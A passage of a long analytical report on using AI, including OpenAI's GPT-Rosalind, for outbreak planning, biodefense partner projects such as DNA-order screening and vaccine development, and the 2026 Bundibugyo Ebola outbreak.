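|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 million | $8 million | Do not prepare them |
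| 20% | $8 million | $8 million | Either |
| 30% | $12 million | $8 million | Prepare them |
| 50% | $20 million | $8 million | Prepare them |

In general, a bed is worth preparing if:

p > c / L

Here p is the chance that a patient will need the bed, c is the cost of the bed, and L is the loss if the patient needs the bed and it isn't available. In the example, c / L is 20%.

The district can apply the same rule to each extra bed when the outbreak could take more than two courses. Suppose there is a 55% chance of 340 cases, a 30% chance of 540 and a 15% chance of 800. The district should prepare 140 extra beds, because there is a 45% chance it will need them, but not the other 260, which it has only a 15% chance of needing.

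Suppose the planner asks a language model whether 400 beds are enough, and there is a 30% chance that R is 2. The model could correctly answer that they will probably be enough, but the district should still prepare 400 more, because 30% is above the 20% threshold. A single confident answer leaves out both the chance of a worse outbreak and the value that someone has put on a patient's bed. A model can't look up that value, and the hospital that pays for the beds and the minister who has to explain a shortage may well disagree about it.

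A more useful answer would give the probability of each course the outbreak could take, the losses the model assumes and the point at which its advice would change. An official who thinks the model has underestimated the losses could then redo the calculation.

Faster preparation also lets officials decide later, with better information. If the district can open beds in 10 days, it can wait until day 20 to decide. By then there would be 225 new cases in the milder course and 400 in the worse one, which are fairly easy to tell apart. If it needs 20 days, it must decide on day 10, when the numbers are closer together, at 150 and 200.

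They would still need to correct the counts for late reports. If the health department has received reports of only 60% of cases, the 400 cases appear as 240, and the district could easily mistake the worse course for the milder one.

Besides adding beds, the district could try to reduce transmission. If an NPI lowered R from 2 to 1.5 from the start, the district would need 460 fewer beds on day 30. A planner who asks only about beds may never see that comparison.

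### OpenAI's proposals and the test it set

In its June action plan, OpenAI proposes using AI for scenario planning, operational playbooks (step-by-step instructions for responders), resource allocation and NPIs. It also wants AI to help scientists, doctors, health officials and emergency services coordinate. The bed problem is an example of resource allocation, and using two values of R is a simple form of scenario planning.

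OpenAI suggests testing these uses in preparedness exercises, tabletop scenarios and limited real operations, with expert review of the results and "clear measures of whether readiness improves". OpenAI expects such exercises to show where AI makes planning faster or more rigorous and where people still have to check it. They could also show which institutions need better data systems or training.

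This is a sensible test, but OpenAI does not seem to have published one. By early December 2026, six months after the plan came out, there was no public account of officials using GPT-Rosalind in an exercise.

A tabletop exercise is fairly cheap to run. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* describes how the spokesperson's office of South Korea's disease-control agency held one on public communication. The office wanted to find out whether its procedures worked at each alert level, whether everyone knew their role, and what to improve. A staff member drafted scenarios about Ebola and bird flu, and three managers reviewed them. Participants received updates, known as injects, and a "red team" looked for weaknesses in their response before a debriefing at the end.

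A language model could draft the injects or play the red team. Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) examined a similar use in *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty*, having ChatGPT-4 write mass-casualty scenarios and scoring them with a validated tool. A good score would mean that the scenario was well made, but not that hospital staff who rehearsed it were better prepared.

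Health agencies held two large exercises shortly before OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense. On 22 and 23 April, more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas took part in Exercise Polaris II, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). They responded to a fictional pandemic and had to find staff to fill gaps.

In May, Kenya rehearsed the first 72 hours of an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, the type of Ebola behind the real 2026 outbreak. The exercise did not test AI, but it gives a good idea of what a planning tool would have to improve. IANPHI's *Smarter Surge for Health Emergencies* (2026) reports that Kenya activated its emergency centre quickly and that health, veterinary and environmental teams worked well together. Several other things went wrong:

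- Local teams missed early warning signs and took too long to check rumours.
- Information went up to national leaders, but decisions did not come back down.
- Nobody had defined the roles of the different agencies or of neighbouring countries.
- Floods and landslides in the scenario overwhelmed teams that were already busy with the outbreak.
- Commanders became overloaded, and it was unclear who would arrange food, rest and accommodation for the extra staff.

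A language model could probably help with some of these problems, for example by spotting tasks that no one has been assigned or turning a national decision into instructions for each county. One county health officer asked for a dashboard showing who was working where. But a model can't give an exhausted team time off, and two governments still have to agree on who does what at their border.

The Kenyan results also suggest ways to measure readiness, such as how long teams take to check a rumour or how many tasks have no owner. Healthbeat's *How AI can help strengthen emergency response to public health threats* (2025) argues that AI could record decisions and measure delays while a response is under way. Reviewers often start this work months later and have to rely on interviews and old records.

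### When a language model drafts the plan

EpiPlanAgent is the closest thing to a direct test of drafting. It uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general-purpose model, and works in four steps:

1. The model reads a short report of an outbreak and identifies the disease.
2. The software retrieves every stored task for that disease.
3. The model checks which triggers the outbreak has met.
4. It writes a task list with deadlines and responsible organisations, then revises it after feedback.

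The stored tasks come from more than 40 official documents and cover eight diseases. Mao and colleagues recruited 25 public-health and emergency professionals and wrote 16 scenarios, two for each disease. Three independent experts compared the resulting task lists with a checklist of essential actions from national guidelines.

| Method | Essential actions included | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 68.7% | 24.5 minutes |
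| EpiPlanAgent, first draft | 78.0% | 1.8 minutes |
| EpiPlanAgent, after revision | 82.4% | 1.5 minutes |

Junior staff who used the system scored 81.7%, almost as well as senior staff at 83.5%. The system could be valuable in a small health department that has no experienced planner.

The revised lists still left out more than one in six essential actions. The completeness score also does not penalize wrong or impossible actions, so a plan that included every item on the checklist would score 100% even if it assigned half of them to an office too small to carry them out.

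The system also had a large advantage over people working by hand, because someone had already sorted the official guidance into tasks for it. So much of the benefit may come from the database, and a well-organised checklist without a language model might have closed part of the gap. With a new disease, there would be no stored tasks to retrieve. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the system doesn't yet replan as case numbers change or supplies run out.

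The improvement may well be real, but its exact size is doubtful because some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives a time saving of 93.9%, which matches the minutes in the table, but the conclusion gives 61.8%. The study describes separate groups for manual and assisted planning, yet its breakdown by seniority counts all 25 people as users of the system. It also reports that 91.5% of participants found the system very or extremely helpful, but no whole number of people out of 25 gives that percentage.

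### When a language model recommends measures

Two studies from January 2026 put language models in charge of simulated epidemics. Both studies' results came from simulations, and no panel of health officials judged the models' advice.

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play the mayor of a city of one million. Each week the model received the latest case count and five examples from its past decisions. It then set business restrictions between 0 (fully open) and 1 (fully closed) for the next seven days.

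The city's epidemic followed SEIR dynamics with an initial R of 2. Full closure cut transmission by 80%, which would bring R down to 0.4. A restriction level of about 0.63 would have held R at 1. The model tended to react late, tightening the rules after cases had risen and relaxing them as cases fell.

The researchers then added a paragraph explaining that infections produce more infections, immunity eventually slows the spread, and restrictions affect future cases. This reduced the year's total cases by about a third. They also tried averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model. This led to about a third more cases than using a single copy when the explanation was left out, but cases fell by about half when it was included.

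Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one bad decision, such as lifting all restrictions, could distort the average. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if nine copies chose the same level and the tenth chose 0, the average would fall by only a tenth. The copies may have shared a tendency to act too late, which averaging can't correct. An official who asks a model the same question ten times should therefore not treat matching answers as independent opinions.

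A bigger limitation is that the study measured infections, forecast errors and the reduction in transmission, but not the economic cost of the restrictions, even though the researchers had told the mayor to consider the economy. Judged by infections alone, closing every business for a year would rate very well. The explanation made the mayor act earlier and more strictly, but the study can't show whether this struck a better balance between reducing infections and protecting the economy.

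*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assigned a language model to each US state and used COVID-19 and travel data from April to December 2020. The models exchanged information and recommended changes to travel between states. In the main version, they could move journeys to different weeks but could not reduce the total number of travellers.

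In a test with five states, the simulation produced 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than the states actually had. The models also did better than simple rules based on expert experience. But R stayed above 1, so the models' recommendations slowed the epidemic without stopping it.

Another measure had worse side effects. In the simulation, each state could halve arrivals from one high-risk state for two weeks, and the travellers it turned away went to other states instead. Infections fell by more than 50% in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. A governor who saw only the result for Texas would miss the increases elsewhere.

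The estimated benefits are probably too high, because people in the simulation travelled when the models' plans scheduled them to. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that politics, administration and poor compliance could reduce the effect, and a state would find it very hard to assign millions of journeys to particular weeks. The results may also reflect hindsight, since the models' training data could have included information about the 2020 epidemic.

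Simulations may be more useful for smaller decisions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study with policymakers in emergency preparedness, warns that the output varies between runs and is difficult to validate. The simulations were more promising where officials knew the normal conditions and could change something specific, such as staffing, routes or the way teams communicate. For example, a hospital can compare a simulated queue with its real one before trying a different layout, but nobody can check a simulated national lockdown that way.

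### Who would use the advice

Many epidemiologists already use language models, but mostly for programming. *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, reports a 2026 survey of 105 people in programmes that train epidemiologists for outbreak work. Two-thirds used AI in their work, but only one in five had any training in it. Use was higher in the European programme (89%) than in the American and Canadian ones (54% each).

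Among those who used AI, 91% used it to fix errors in code and 75% used it to write code. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool. Some 41% reported barriers, including limited access, unclear rules at their institution and doubts about accuracy.

These habits fit the evidence on modelling, where language models have been most successful at writing code. They prepare people less well for using a model to plan a response. A programmer can run a script and see whether it works, but an official may not find out that a plan is bad until people are following it. The survey also covered trainees in wealthy countries, not the hospital managers and emergency directors who would make many of the decisions.

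Some physicians want much stronger oversight before public-health agencies use these tools. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* covers a September 2026 commentary by Terry Adirim and Amy Molten. They argue that agencies are adopting AI haphazardly, without the validation standards that apply to other health measures. They want developers to test tools separately on the populations the tools will affect, and to involve those communities.

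Overlooking vulnerable groups is a practical problem for response planning as well as an ethical one. A model could recommend that every infected person isolate at home, which homeless people and prisoners in crowded prisons cannot do. Adirim and Molten name both groups among those at risk from poorly governed AI. A plan with this flaw could easily still get a good average score.

The comparison with other health measures is slightly unfair to AI, because nobody runs clinical trials on emergency plans written by people either. It would be fairer to test both kinds of plan in the same exercise. But a language model can give hundreds of health departments the same bad advice at once, so there is good reason to require more evidence for its plans.

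In the United States, there may also be fewer people to use the advice. The president's 2027 budget request would shrink the federal preparedness agency and end the Hospital Preparedness Program, but Buntz notes that it would spare the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medical supplies. If Congress accepted the request, the country would keep these supplies but spend less on preparing the hospitals that have to use them.

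### Would faster drafting help?

Critics of AI planning can point out that most emergency plans fail because there aren't enough nurses, because two agencies each think the other is in charge, or because nobody has practised, rather than because someone wrote them too slowly. EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* quotes a Brazilian health official who made a similar point after Polaris II: "It is not enough to have plans on paper".

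*Emergency and disaster preparedness in the zonal hospitals* found that every general public hospital it studied in the Somali region of eastern Ethiopia had a response plan, but none had separate plans for particular hazards and none held drills. Response and recovery scored 41.3%, the lowest of seven areas of preparedness, although the scores are based on staff opinions of their hospitals, not on an inspection.

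A language model could draft a separate plan for cholera or floods in an afternoon, which a hospital with few staff might otherwise never write. Writing plans by hand also takes time from the people who would organise drills. EpiPlanAgent saved 23 minutes per task list, or about six hours across all 16 scenarios. A complete hospital plan takes much longer to write than a task list, so the saving could be larger.

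Uganda goes beyond drafting and uses AI to help decide whom to send. IANPHI describes a tool that the health ministry and the national public-health institute already use to simulate staffing needs and put together response teams. It runs on a server in Kampala and covers 24 priority diseases and unknown illnesses. Its directory lists about 1,200 responders, but the language models never receive their names or contact details. Uganda can switch between models so that it doesn't depend on one company.

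The directory is at least as important as the AI. Organisers contacted responders on WhatsApp to check their training, past deployments and availability, and had confirmed these details for 458 by July. About 60% of responders were still unconfirmed, so a model could recommend someone who has changed jobs or is already working on another outbreak. The Ugandan team also found that it still needed mathematical models to work out how many staff of each type an outbreak requires.

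Two Ebola outbreaks, a national election and a change of leadership interrupted the project. Officials worried about information security, and decisions about whom to deploy were politically sensitive. The project team concluded that deployment is political as well as technical, which supports the critics. Software can suggest a response team within minutes, but an official with the authority to send it still has to agree.

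The critics are therefore right about what limits most responses, but drafting tools can still help, probably most in departments that have the authority to act but too few people to prepare. The benefit depends on how the department uses the time saved. It will be better prepared if it spends that time on drills and on checking its staff list, but could end up worse off if it uses the software to justify cutting its planner's job.

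## What the named partners did with GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI named four partners when it launched Rosalind Biodefense, and press coverage added a fifth. Fourth Eon Biosecurity and SecureDNA screen orders for synthetic DNA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs medical countermeasures, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) engineers proteins, and CEPI funds vaccine development. None of these projects is mainly about outbreak detection, spread modelling or emergency planning, although OpenAI indicated that the first group of developers' work also included early detection.

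The wording at launch was cautious. OpenAI quoted Fourth Eon as "excited to test" the model and Livermore as "examining" AI tools. APL "intends to integrate" the model, and CEPI was just getting access. Neither the launch coverage nor CEPI's August review of its Ebola work credits GPT-Rosalind with a finished tool or a measured result. Partners could still have unannounced results, and Livermore and APL do a good deal of work they can't publish.

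### Fourth Eon and SecureDNA: screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Some laboratories make their own on a benchtop machine. Vaccine developers and university laboratories depend on such services, but a company could also receive an order for DNA from a dangerous virus. Many companies therefore screen orders before filling them, usually in three steps:

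1. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern.
2. If there is a match, a specialist works out what the DNA does and whether this customer has a good reason to want it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need a gene from a dangerous virus.
3. The company fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

Fourth Eon works on function-based screening, a newer method that predicts what the DNA, or the protein it encodes, would do. A database, by contrast, can contain only sequences that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. MATS's *Fourth Eon Biosecurity*, a project listing from a research fellowship in AI safety, mentions some properties these predictions could use, including a protein's structure, its surface charge and the reactions it speeds up.

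Gary Abel, Fourth Eon's chief scientist, said at launch that the company wanted to test GPT-Rosalind in systems that "analyze sequences and generate detailed threat assessments". The model would probably be most useful for the threat assessments. It could run several prediction programs, compare their results, search the literature and write a summary for the specialist. OpenAI trained it to use scientific software in this way.

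Screening has the same false-alarm problem as outbreak detection, because nearly all customers are legitimate. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a month and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Specialists have to clear 1,000 legitimate orders, which takes 500 hours at half an hour each. If a draft assessment cut the time to 10 minutes, they would need about 170 hours, and customers would get their DNA sooner. But a tired specialist could also approve an order that deserved a closer look because the draft was confidently worded and well written. Any test of the model should therefore count wrong decisions as well as hours saved.

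In its MATS listing, Fourth Eon invites fellows to develop and test AI agents that run biological software and turn the results into a risk assessment, which is very close to what Abel described. Fourth Eon was evidently still treating this as a research question when it wrote the listing, which does not mention GPT-Rosalind.

SecureDNA offers a free, automated service that checks orders against a regularly updated database while keeping customers' sequences private. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reported that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA "are using the model for DNA screening". This describes more progress at Fourth Eon than Abel's own statement did, so it may overstate SecureDNA's progress too.

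The Decoder doesn't explain what SecureDNA would use the model for. SecureDNA seems unlikely to have GPT-Rosalind read every order, because it would have to send customers' sequences to OpenAI, which would undermine the privacy it promises. It would be easier to use the model to maintain the database. GPT-Rosalind could read new research on pathogens and suggest entries for experts to review.

Fourth Eon and SecureDNA could measure the benefit of GPT-Rosalind fairly easily. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building on screening benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency. Each developer could run the same test sequences through its system with GPT-Rosalind, with a cheaper general model and with neither.

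Better software helps only the companies that screen, and screening has been voluntary for most of its history. Hopkins describes growing support in both US parties and the industry for legal requirements, but warns of gridlock in Congress. US rules could have a wide effect, since foreign companies would have to follow them to keep their American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. GPT-Rosalind might help with accuracy and convenience, but the first goal depends mostly on legislation. According to IFP, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was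 among the technology executives and scientists who signed a public letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory.

DNA screening can prevent some deliberate or careless releases, but it can't prevent a virus from passing from an animal to a person, which is how Ebola outbreaks usually start. It is therefore separate from the three public-health tasks. The underlying research could help with outbreak detection, though, because a laboratory that finds an unfamiliar sequence in wastewater also needs to know what that sequence does.

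### Lawrence Livermore: designing countermeasures

Livermore is a US national laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research and supercomputers. Its biological programme combines AI, simulation and laboratory tests to design drugs and other countermeasures. This kind of work goes in rounds:

1. Scientists choose a target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus.
2. Software proposes molecules that might attach to it.
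3. A supercomputer simulates how well each one would work.
4. The laboratory makes and tests the most promising ones.
5. Scientists use the results to improve the next round of designs.

Simulation is valuable because a laboratory can test only a small fraction of the possible molecules. Suppose software proposes 10,000 antibodies, of which 1% would work, and the laboratory has time to test 100. If the laboratory picks them at random, it will find one that works, on average. If simulation helps it choose antibodies with a 10% success rate, it will find ten on average. To improve on this, a language model would have to raise that rate further or reduce the number of rounds of testing.

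Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, hoped that AI could help scientists interpret data and existing knowledge, identify stronger candidates, and connect design, simulation and experiments more efficiently. GPT-Rosalind looks best suited to the last of these. It could write the code that passes results from one program to the next, or compare a failed experiment with what the simulation predicted.

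There is less reason to expect GPT-Rosalind to choose good candidates by itself. In OpenAI's June safety tests, it scored only 3.1% at picking out the protein that binds a given target. Livermore already has specialised software for that job, which the model could run instead of guessing.

Sundaram referred to "advanced AI tools" without naming GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI did not name the model in its description of Livermore's work either. Buntz wrote that the laboratory "is pairing the model with its supercomputing and simulation work". That is a natural reading of an announcement about GPT-Rosalind, but it is a stronger claim than Livermore made. OpenAI had already deployed its models at three national laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. If Livermore later credits OpenAI with a promising drug, readers will need to check which model the laboratory used.

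Neither OpenAI nor Buntz reports a drug candidate from the collaboration, but six months would be very fast for one, so this isn't a sign of failure. The laboratory could publish a useful comparison much sooner, of the share of successful candidates with and without the model. Even a very good result would be about countermeasures, and little evidence of how well the model can detect or forecast an outbreak.

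### Johns Hopkins APL: engineering proteins

APL is a Johns Hopkins University research centre that works mainly for the US government. It planned to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for engineering enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. It aimed to screen mutant enzymes faster, for treatments and countermeasures and for studying new biological threats.

An enzyme is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard types. Replacing one can make the enzyme faster, more stable or useless. An enzyme with 300 amino acids has 300 × 19 = 5,700 possible single replacements, and a well-equipped laboratory could test most of them. But there are about 16 million ways to make two replacements at once, far too many to test, so researchers need a good way to decide which ones to try.

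GPT-Rosalind could read other laboratories' findings on similar enzymes, analyse the latest results and suggest the next set of mutants. This project matches the model's training better than the others announced at launch, because OpenAI tuned the model for protein engineering. APL should compare GPT-Rosalind with newer general models, because GPT-6 models had designed working binding proteins by November.

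The launch statement about APL, which uses the words "intends to integrate", is the clearest of the four. It specifies where the model will go and makes clear that the integration had not happened yet. OpenAI gave no date for it. After the integration, APL could measure the benefit by counting how many mutants it has to make before finding one that is good enough.

Studying new threats is the part of the project closest to public health. Several antiviral drugs work by blocking a virus's enzymes, so if a new variant has a changed enzyme, doctors need to know whether the drug still works. A platform that predicts the effects of mutations could help, although its predictions would be more useful for choosing treatments than for detecting outbreaks or planning hospital care.

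Readers could easily confuse this project with PandemicLLM, the earlier forecasting model from Johns Hopkins, which does not use GPT-Rosalind.

### CEPI: the 100 Days Mission and the Ebola vaccines

CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a safe, effective and accessible vaccine ready in as little as 100 days after the world identifies a new pandemic threat. In *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, an interview on CEPI's website, deputy chief executive Aurélia Nguyen told Kelland that this requires scientists to have studied each dangerous family of viruses in advance. She said that manufacturers and regulators also need agreed plans, and that the people who would run the trials need to be ready to start.

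The Bundibugyo outbreak tested the mission. No vaccine against this type of Ebola was licensed when WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026. OpenAI announced CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind 12 days later and mentioned the outbreak as part of CEPI's work. Nguyen thought a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely, mainly because the world was not prepared enough, but expected the first human trials as early as July.

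The forecast was right on both counts. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the mission, described the situation on 31 July in *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). CEPI published its own review, *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), on 25 August.

| Vaccine | Developer | Day 75 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChAdOx1-BDBV | University of Oxford and Serum Institute of India | First vaccination on 24 July | In a Phase 1 trial |
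| mRNA-1469 | Moderna | Trial due to start in August | In a Phase 1 trial |
| rVSV-BDBV-GP | IAVI, a nonprofit vaccine developer | In development, with a new manufacturing partner | Partner preparing to make trial doses |
| A second rVSV vaccine | Public Health Vaccines | In development | In development |
| Ervebo, licensed against the Zaire type of Ebola | Merck | WHO's advisers recommend it only for controlled research | 20,000 doses for a Phase 3 trial and 50,000 for frontline and health workers |

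A Phase 1 trial tests whether a vaccine is safe and produces an immune response, usually in a small group of healthy adults. Oxford's trial was for 50 people. So on day 100, nobody knew whether either of the two new vaccines prevented the disease. CEPI and its partners were still preparing the larger trial that could test this. CEPI aimed to bring at least two vaccines to emergency authorisation.

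The response was still fast. The first volunteer received Oxford's vaccine 68 days after WHO declared the emergency. CEPI calculates that vaccines of this type reached human trials in half the time they took in the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, counting from the first case reported to WHO.

CEPI credits preparation for this speed. For all the leading vaccines, developers insert genetic material from the new virus into a delivery system they have used before, which allowed the Serum Institute to make trial doses in two weeks once it had the materials. CEPI also activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and other specialists within three days of the emergency declaration. The Uganda Virus Research Institute already had samples from survivors and laboratory tests from earlier work.

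The review mentions neither AI nor GPT-Rosalind. The review is short, and CEPI may not have thought it worth mentioning if staff used the model to read papers or draft reports. But the review is about what sped up vaccine research and manufacturing, so CEPI would probably have included GPT-Rosalind if it had made a large difference in the first 100 days. There is still no public evidence for Buntz's statement at launch that CEPI "is applying" the model to the mission.

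CEPI got access to GPT-Rosalind near the end of the first two weeks after the emergency declaration. Within those two weeks, it had invested more than $60 million in vaccines on three platforms, so the model had little opportunity to influence the main decisions.

Designing the vaccine wasn't the slow part either. CEPI notes that Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours. Even if AI cut that to zero, a 100-day schedule would still take 98.5 days. Better design could save more time if it prevented a vaccine from failing in trials, but nobody would know by day 100 whether it had.

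CEPI's review describes several other delays. Researchers needed cross-border agreements to move samples, and transport was difficult to organise. At first, there weren't enough places to test the vaccines in animals, and laboratories still lacked a quick way to measure the immune response to Bundibugyo virus. According to IPPS, much of the money needed for vaccine research over the following six to nine months was also unsecured. GPT-Rosalind could have done little about these delays.

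GPT-Rosalind might help more between outbreaks than during them. IPPS describes a trial of Ebola treatments that enrolled its first patient about six weeks after the emergency declaration. The trial could start that quickly because researchers had finalised the core protocol in February 2024 and only had to add sections for the virus and countries involved. CEPI could use the model to draft similar protocols for other virus families while experts and regulators still have time to correct them.

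Spread modelling also matters to CEPI because a vaccine trial needs enough cases to show whether the vaccine works. A trial might, for example, compare 10,000 people who receive a vaccine that prevents 80% of cases with 10,000 similar people who do not receive it.

| Risk of infection during the trial, without the vaccine | Unvaccinated cases | Vaccinated cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 20 | 4 |
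| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 |

The trial in the first row would give good evidence that the vaccine works, but the trial in the second row probably would not, even though the vaccine is equally effective in both. Researchers therefore need to predict which areas will have cases over the next few months. Nguyen told Kelland that nobody yet knew how far or fast the outbreak would spread, so nobody knew how long the trials would take. CEPI's calls for research proposals covered epidemiological modelling, but OpenAI linked CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind with vaccines and did not mention forecasts.

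CEPI's *Artificial intelligence* describes plans for CEPI's own, larger AI project, a Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which it compares to ChatGPT for vaccine developers. The Engine would combine gene sequences, possible mutations, epidemiological data, approval rules and manufacturing information. GPT-Rosalind could be part of such a system, but the plan does not mention OpenAI.

### Who was working on early detection?

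OpenAI wrote that the first developers' work ranged from "prevention and early detection to societal resilience and medical countermeasure development". Of these areas, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA cover only prevention, so the first group probably also included at least one developer working on outbreak detection and another on societal resilience, a broad term that could cover emergency planning.

Neither Buntz nor The Decoder names these developers. OpenAI's announcement isn't a dependable list because copies of it differ, and one from September lacks the passage on Fourth Eon. The partners most relevant to the three public-health tasks may be the least visible, so we can't conclude that no partner worked on those tasks.

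SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, is an obvious candidate for Rosalind Biodefense. Its detection team uses metagenomic sequencing to search wastewater and nasal swabs for new or engineered pathogens. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has given the team $17.2 million. That grant does not by itself make SecureBio part of Rosalind Biodefense, and SecureBio's account of it does not mention GPT-Rosalind.

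SecureBio's detection system is already running, unlike the partners' projects. *Transcript* (Kaufman, 2026), a talk by the head of the team, describes its growth "from a concept to a running system". With the grant, SecureBio aims to produce usable results three days after taking a sample, down from 14. It also plans to read more genetic material each week and collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

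If R is 2 and the generation interval is 10 days, new cases slightly more than double in 11 days. With those 11 days saved, officials would get the warning when the outbreak was less than half as large, provided that the sample already contained the virus.

SecureBio expects most of the time saved to come from operational changes such as transporting samples faster, automating laboratory work and reorganising its data processing. Its laboratory can already handle more than 80 samples a week but runs well below that because sequencing supplies are expensive.

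SecureBio uses AI in the system to analyse sequences that other software has flagged, but it does not name the model. Whether AI would help at other stages is an open question. In MATS's *Evan Fields*, a proposal for another fellowship project, SecureBio scientist Evan Fields writes that he knows of no serious work on which AI tools suit which stages of metagenomic detection.

Cost is a large part of the problem, and for now a language model is affordable only after cheaper software has discarded nearly all the reads. SecureBio generates about 50 billion read pairs a week, each made up of two short pieces of genetic sequence. If a pair took 100 tokens, reading them all with GPT-Rosalind at October's prices would cost about $25 million a week. Checking 1,000 flagged sequences, with 10,000 tokens of supporting material for each, would cost about $50.

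The grant also creates a possible conflict of interest, since SecureBio evaluates the models of the company whose foundation is funding it. SecureBio responds that a separate team with its own leadership and budget does the evaluations, that only the detection team can use the money, and that the grant doesn't limit what anyone publishes. These protections are sensible, but they don't completely remove the concern, because the organisation as a whole still benefits from good relations with a large donor.

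### Governments that joined later

At launch, OpenAI told Buntz that it was moving to add federal agencies focused on public health. Neither OpenAI nor the press seems to have named one since. Livermore is a federal laboratory, but it belongs to the Department of Energy and isn't responsible for running outbreak responses. An agency such as CDC would be a much better test of the three public-health uses because it has surveillance data, forecasters and emergency staff.

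On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced a new nonprofit, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is providing £100 million. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense.

The lab's first two aims are early detection and faster development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will work alongside the UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks in England, and the national agency for animal and plant health. The lab is the first publicly named member of the programme with both an explicit detection task and close links to the people who would act on an alarm.

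The lab had only just been announced, so it had no tool to show. Model credits can't pay for wastewater samplers or a nurse to take swabs, so the government's money may matter more at the start.

It may also be hard to tell how much GPT-Rosalind contributes. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, and Google DeepMind expects to provide access to Gemini and specialised science models. A successful detector could use several companies' models, or a different one at each stage. But few organisations will be better placed to compare the models on the same outbreak data.

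### Projects and results by December 2026

| Partner | Task | Status at launch | Latest public result | Public-health task served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Screening DNA orders by function | About to test the model | No GPT-Rosalind result found; AI agents for screening listed as a research topic | None directly |
| SecureDNA | Screening DNA orders against a database | "Using" the model, according to The Decoder | No GPT-Rosalind result found | None directly |
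| Lawrence Livermore | Designing and evaluating countermeasures | Examining AI tools with OpenAI | No GPT-Rosalind result found | None directly |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Screening mutant enzymes | Intended to integrate the model | No GPT-Rosalind result found | None directly |
| CEPI | Developing vaccines faster | Getting access | Two Bundibugyo vaccines in Phase 1 trials by 25 August, with no credit to AI | None directly; vaccine trials need spread modelling |
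| Unnamed developers in the first group | Early detection and societal resilience | OpenAI supporting their work | Unknown | Detection, and possibly planning |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Early detection and countermeasures | Joined in October | Funding and aims announced, no tool yet | Detection |

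## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak

When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, an Ebola epidemic had probably been spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) for about three months, though officials had identified it only two weeks earlier. The epidemic shows where detection, modelling and response are hard in practice. But it began in a conflict zone and involved a virus with no licensed vaccine, so responders may face different obstacles in the next epidemic.

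### Course of the outbreak

Like other types of Ebola, Bundibugyo virus spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill or has died. Symptoms appear 2 to 21 days after infection, and people usually can't infect others until symptoms start. In its first report on the outbreak, WHO (2026) noted that the virus had killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients in earlier outbreaks in Uganda (2007) and the DRC (2012).

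The epidemic seems to have started in Ituri, a north-eastern DRC province that borders Uganda and South Sudan. It has since reached eight provinces. By 2 December 2026 the DRC had reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 affected health zones (the country's health districts).

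The table shows how the outbreak grew. The May figures come from *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026), and the July figures come from *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026). The August, November and December figures come from WHO.

| Date | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | Health zones affected |
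|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 27 May | 125 | 17 | 13 |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 45 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 60 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 69 |

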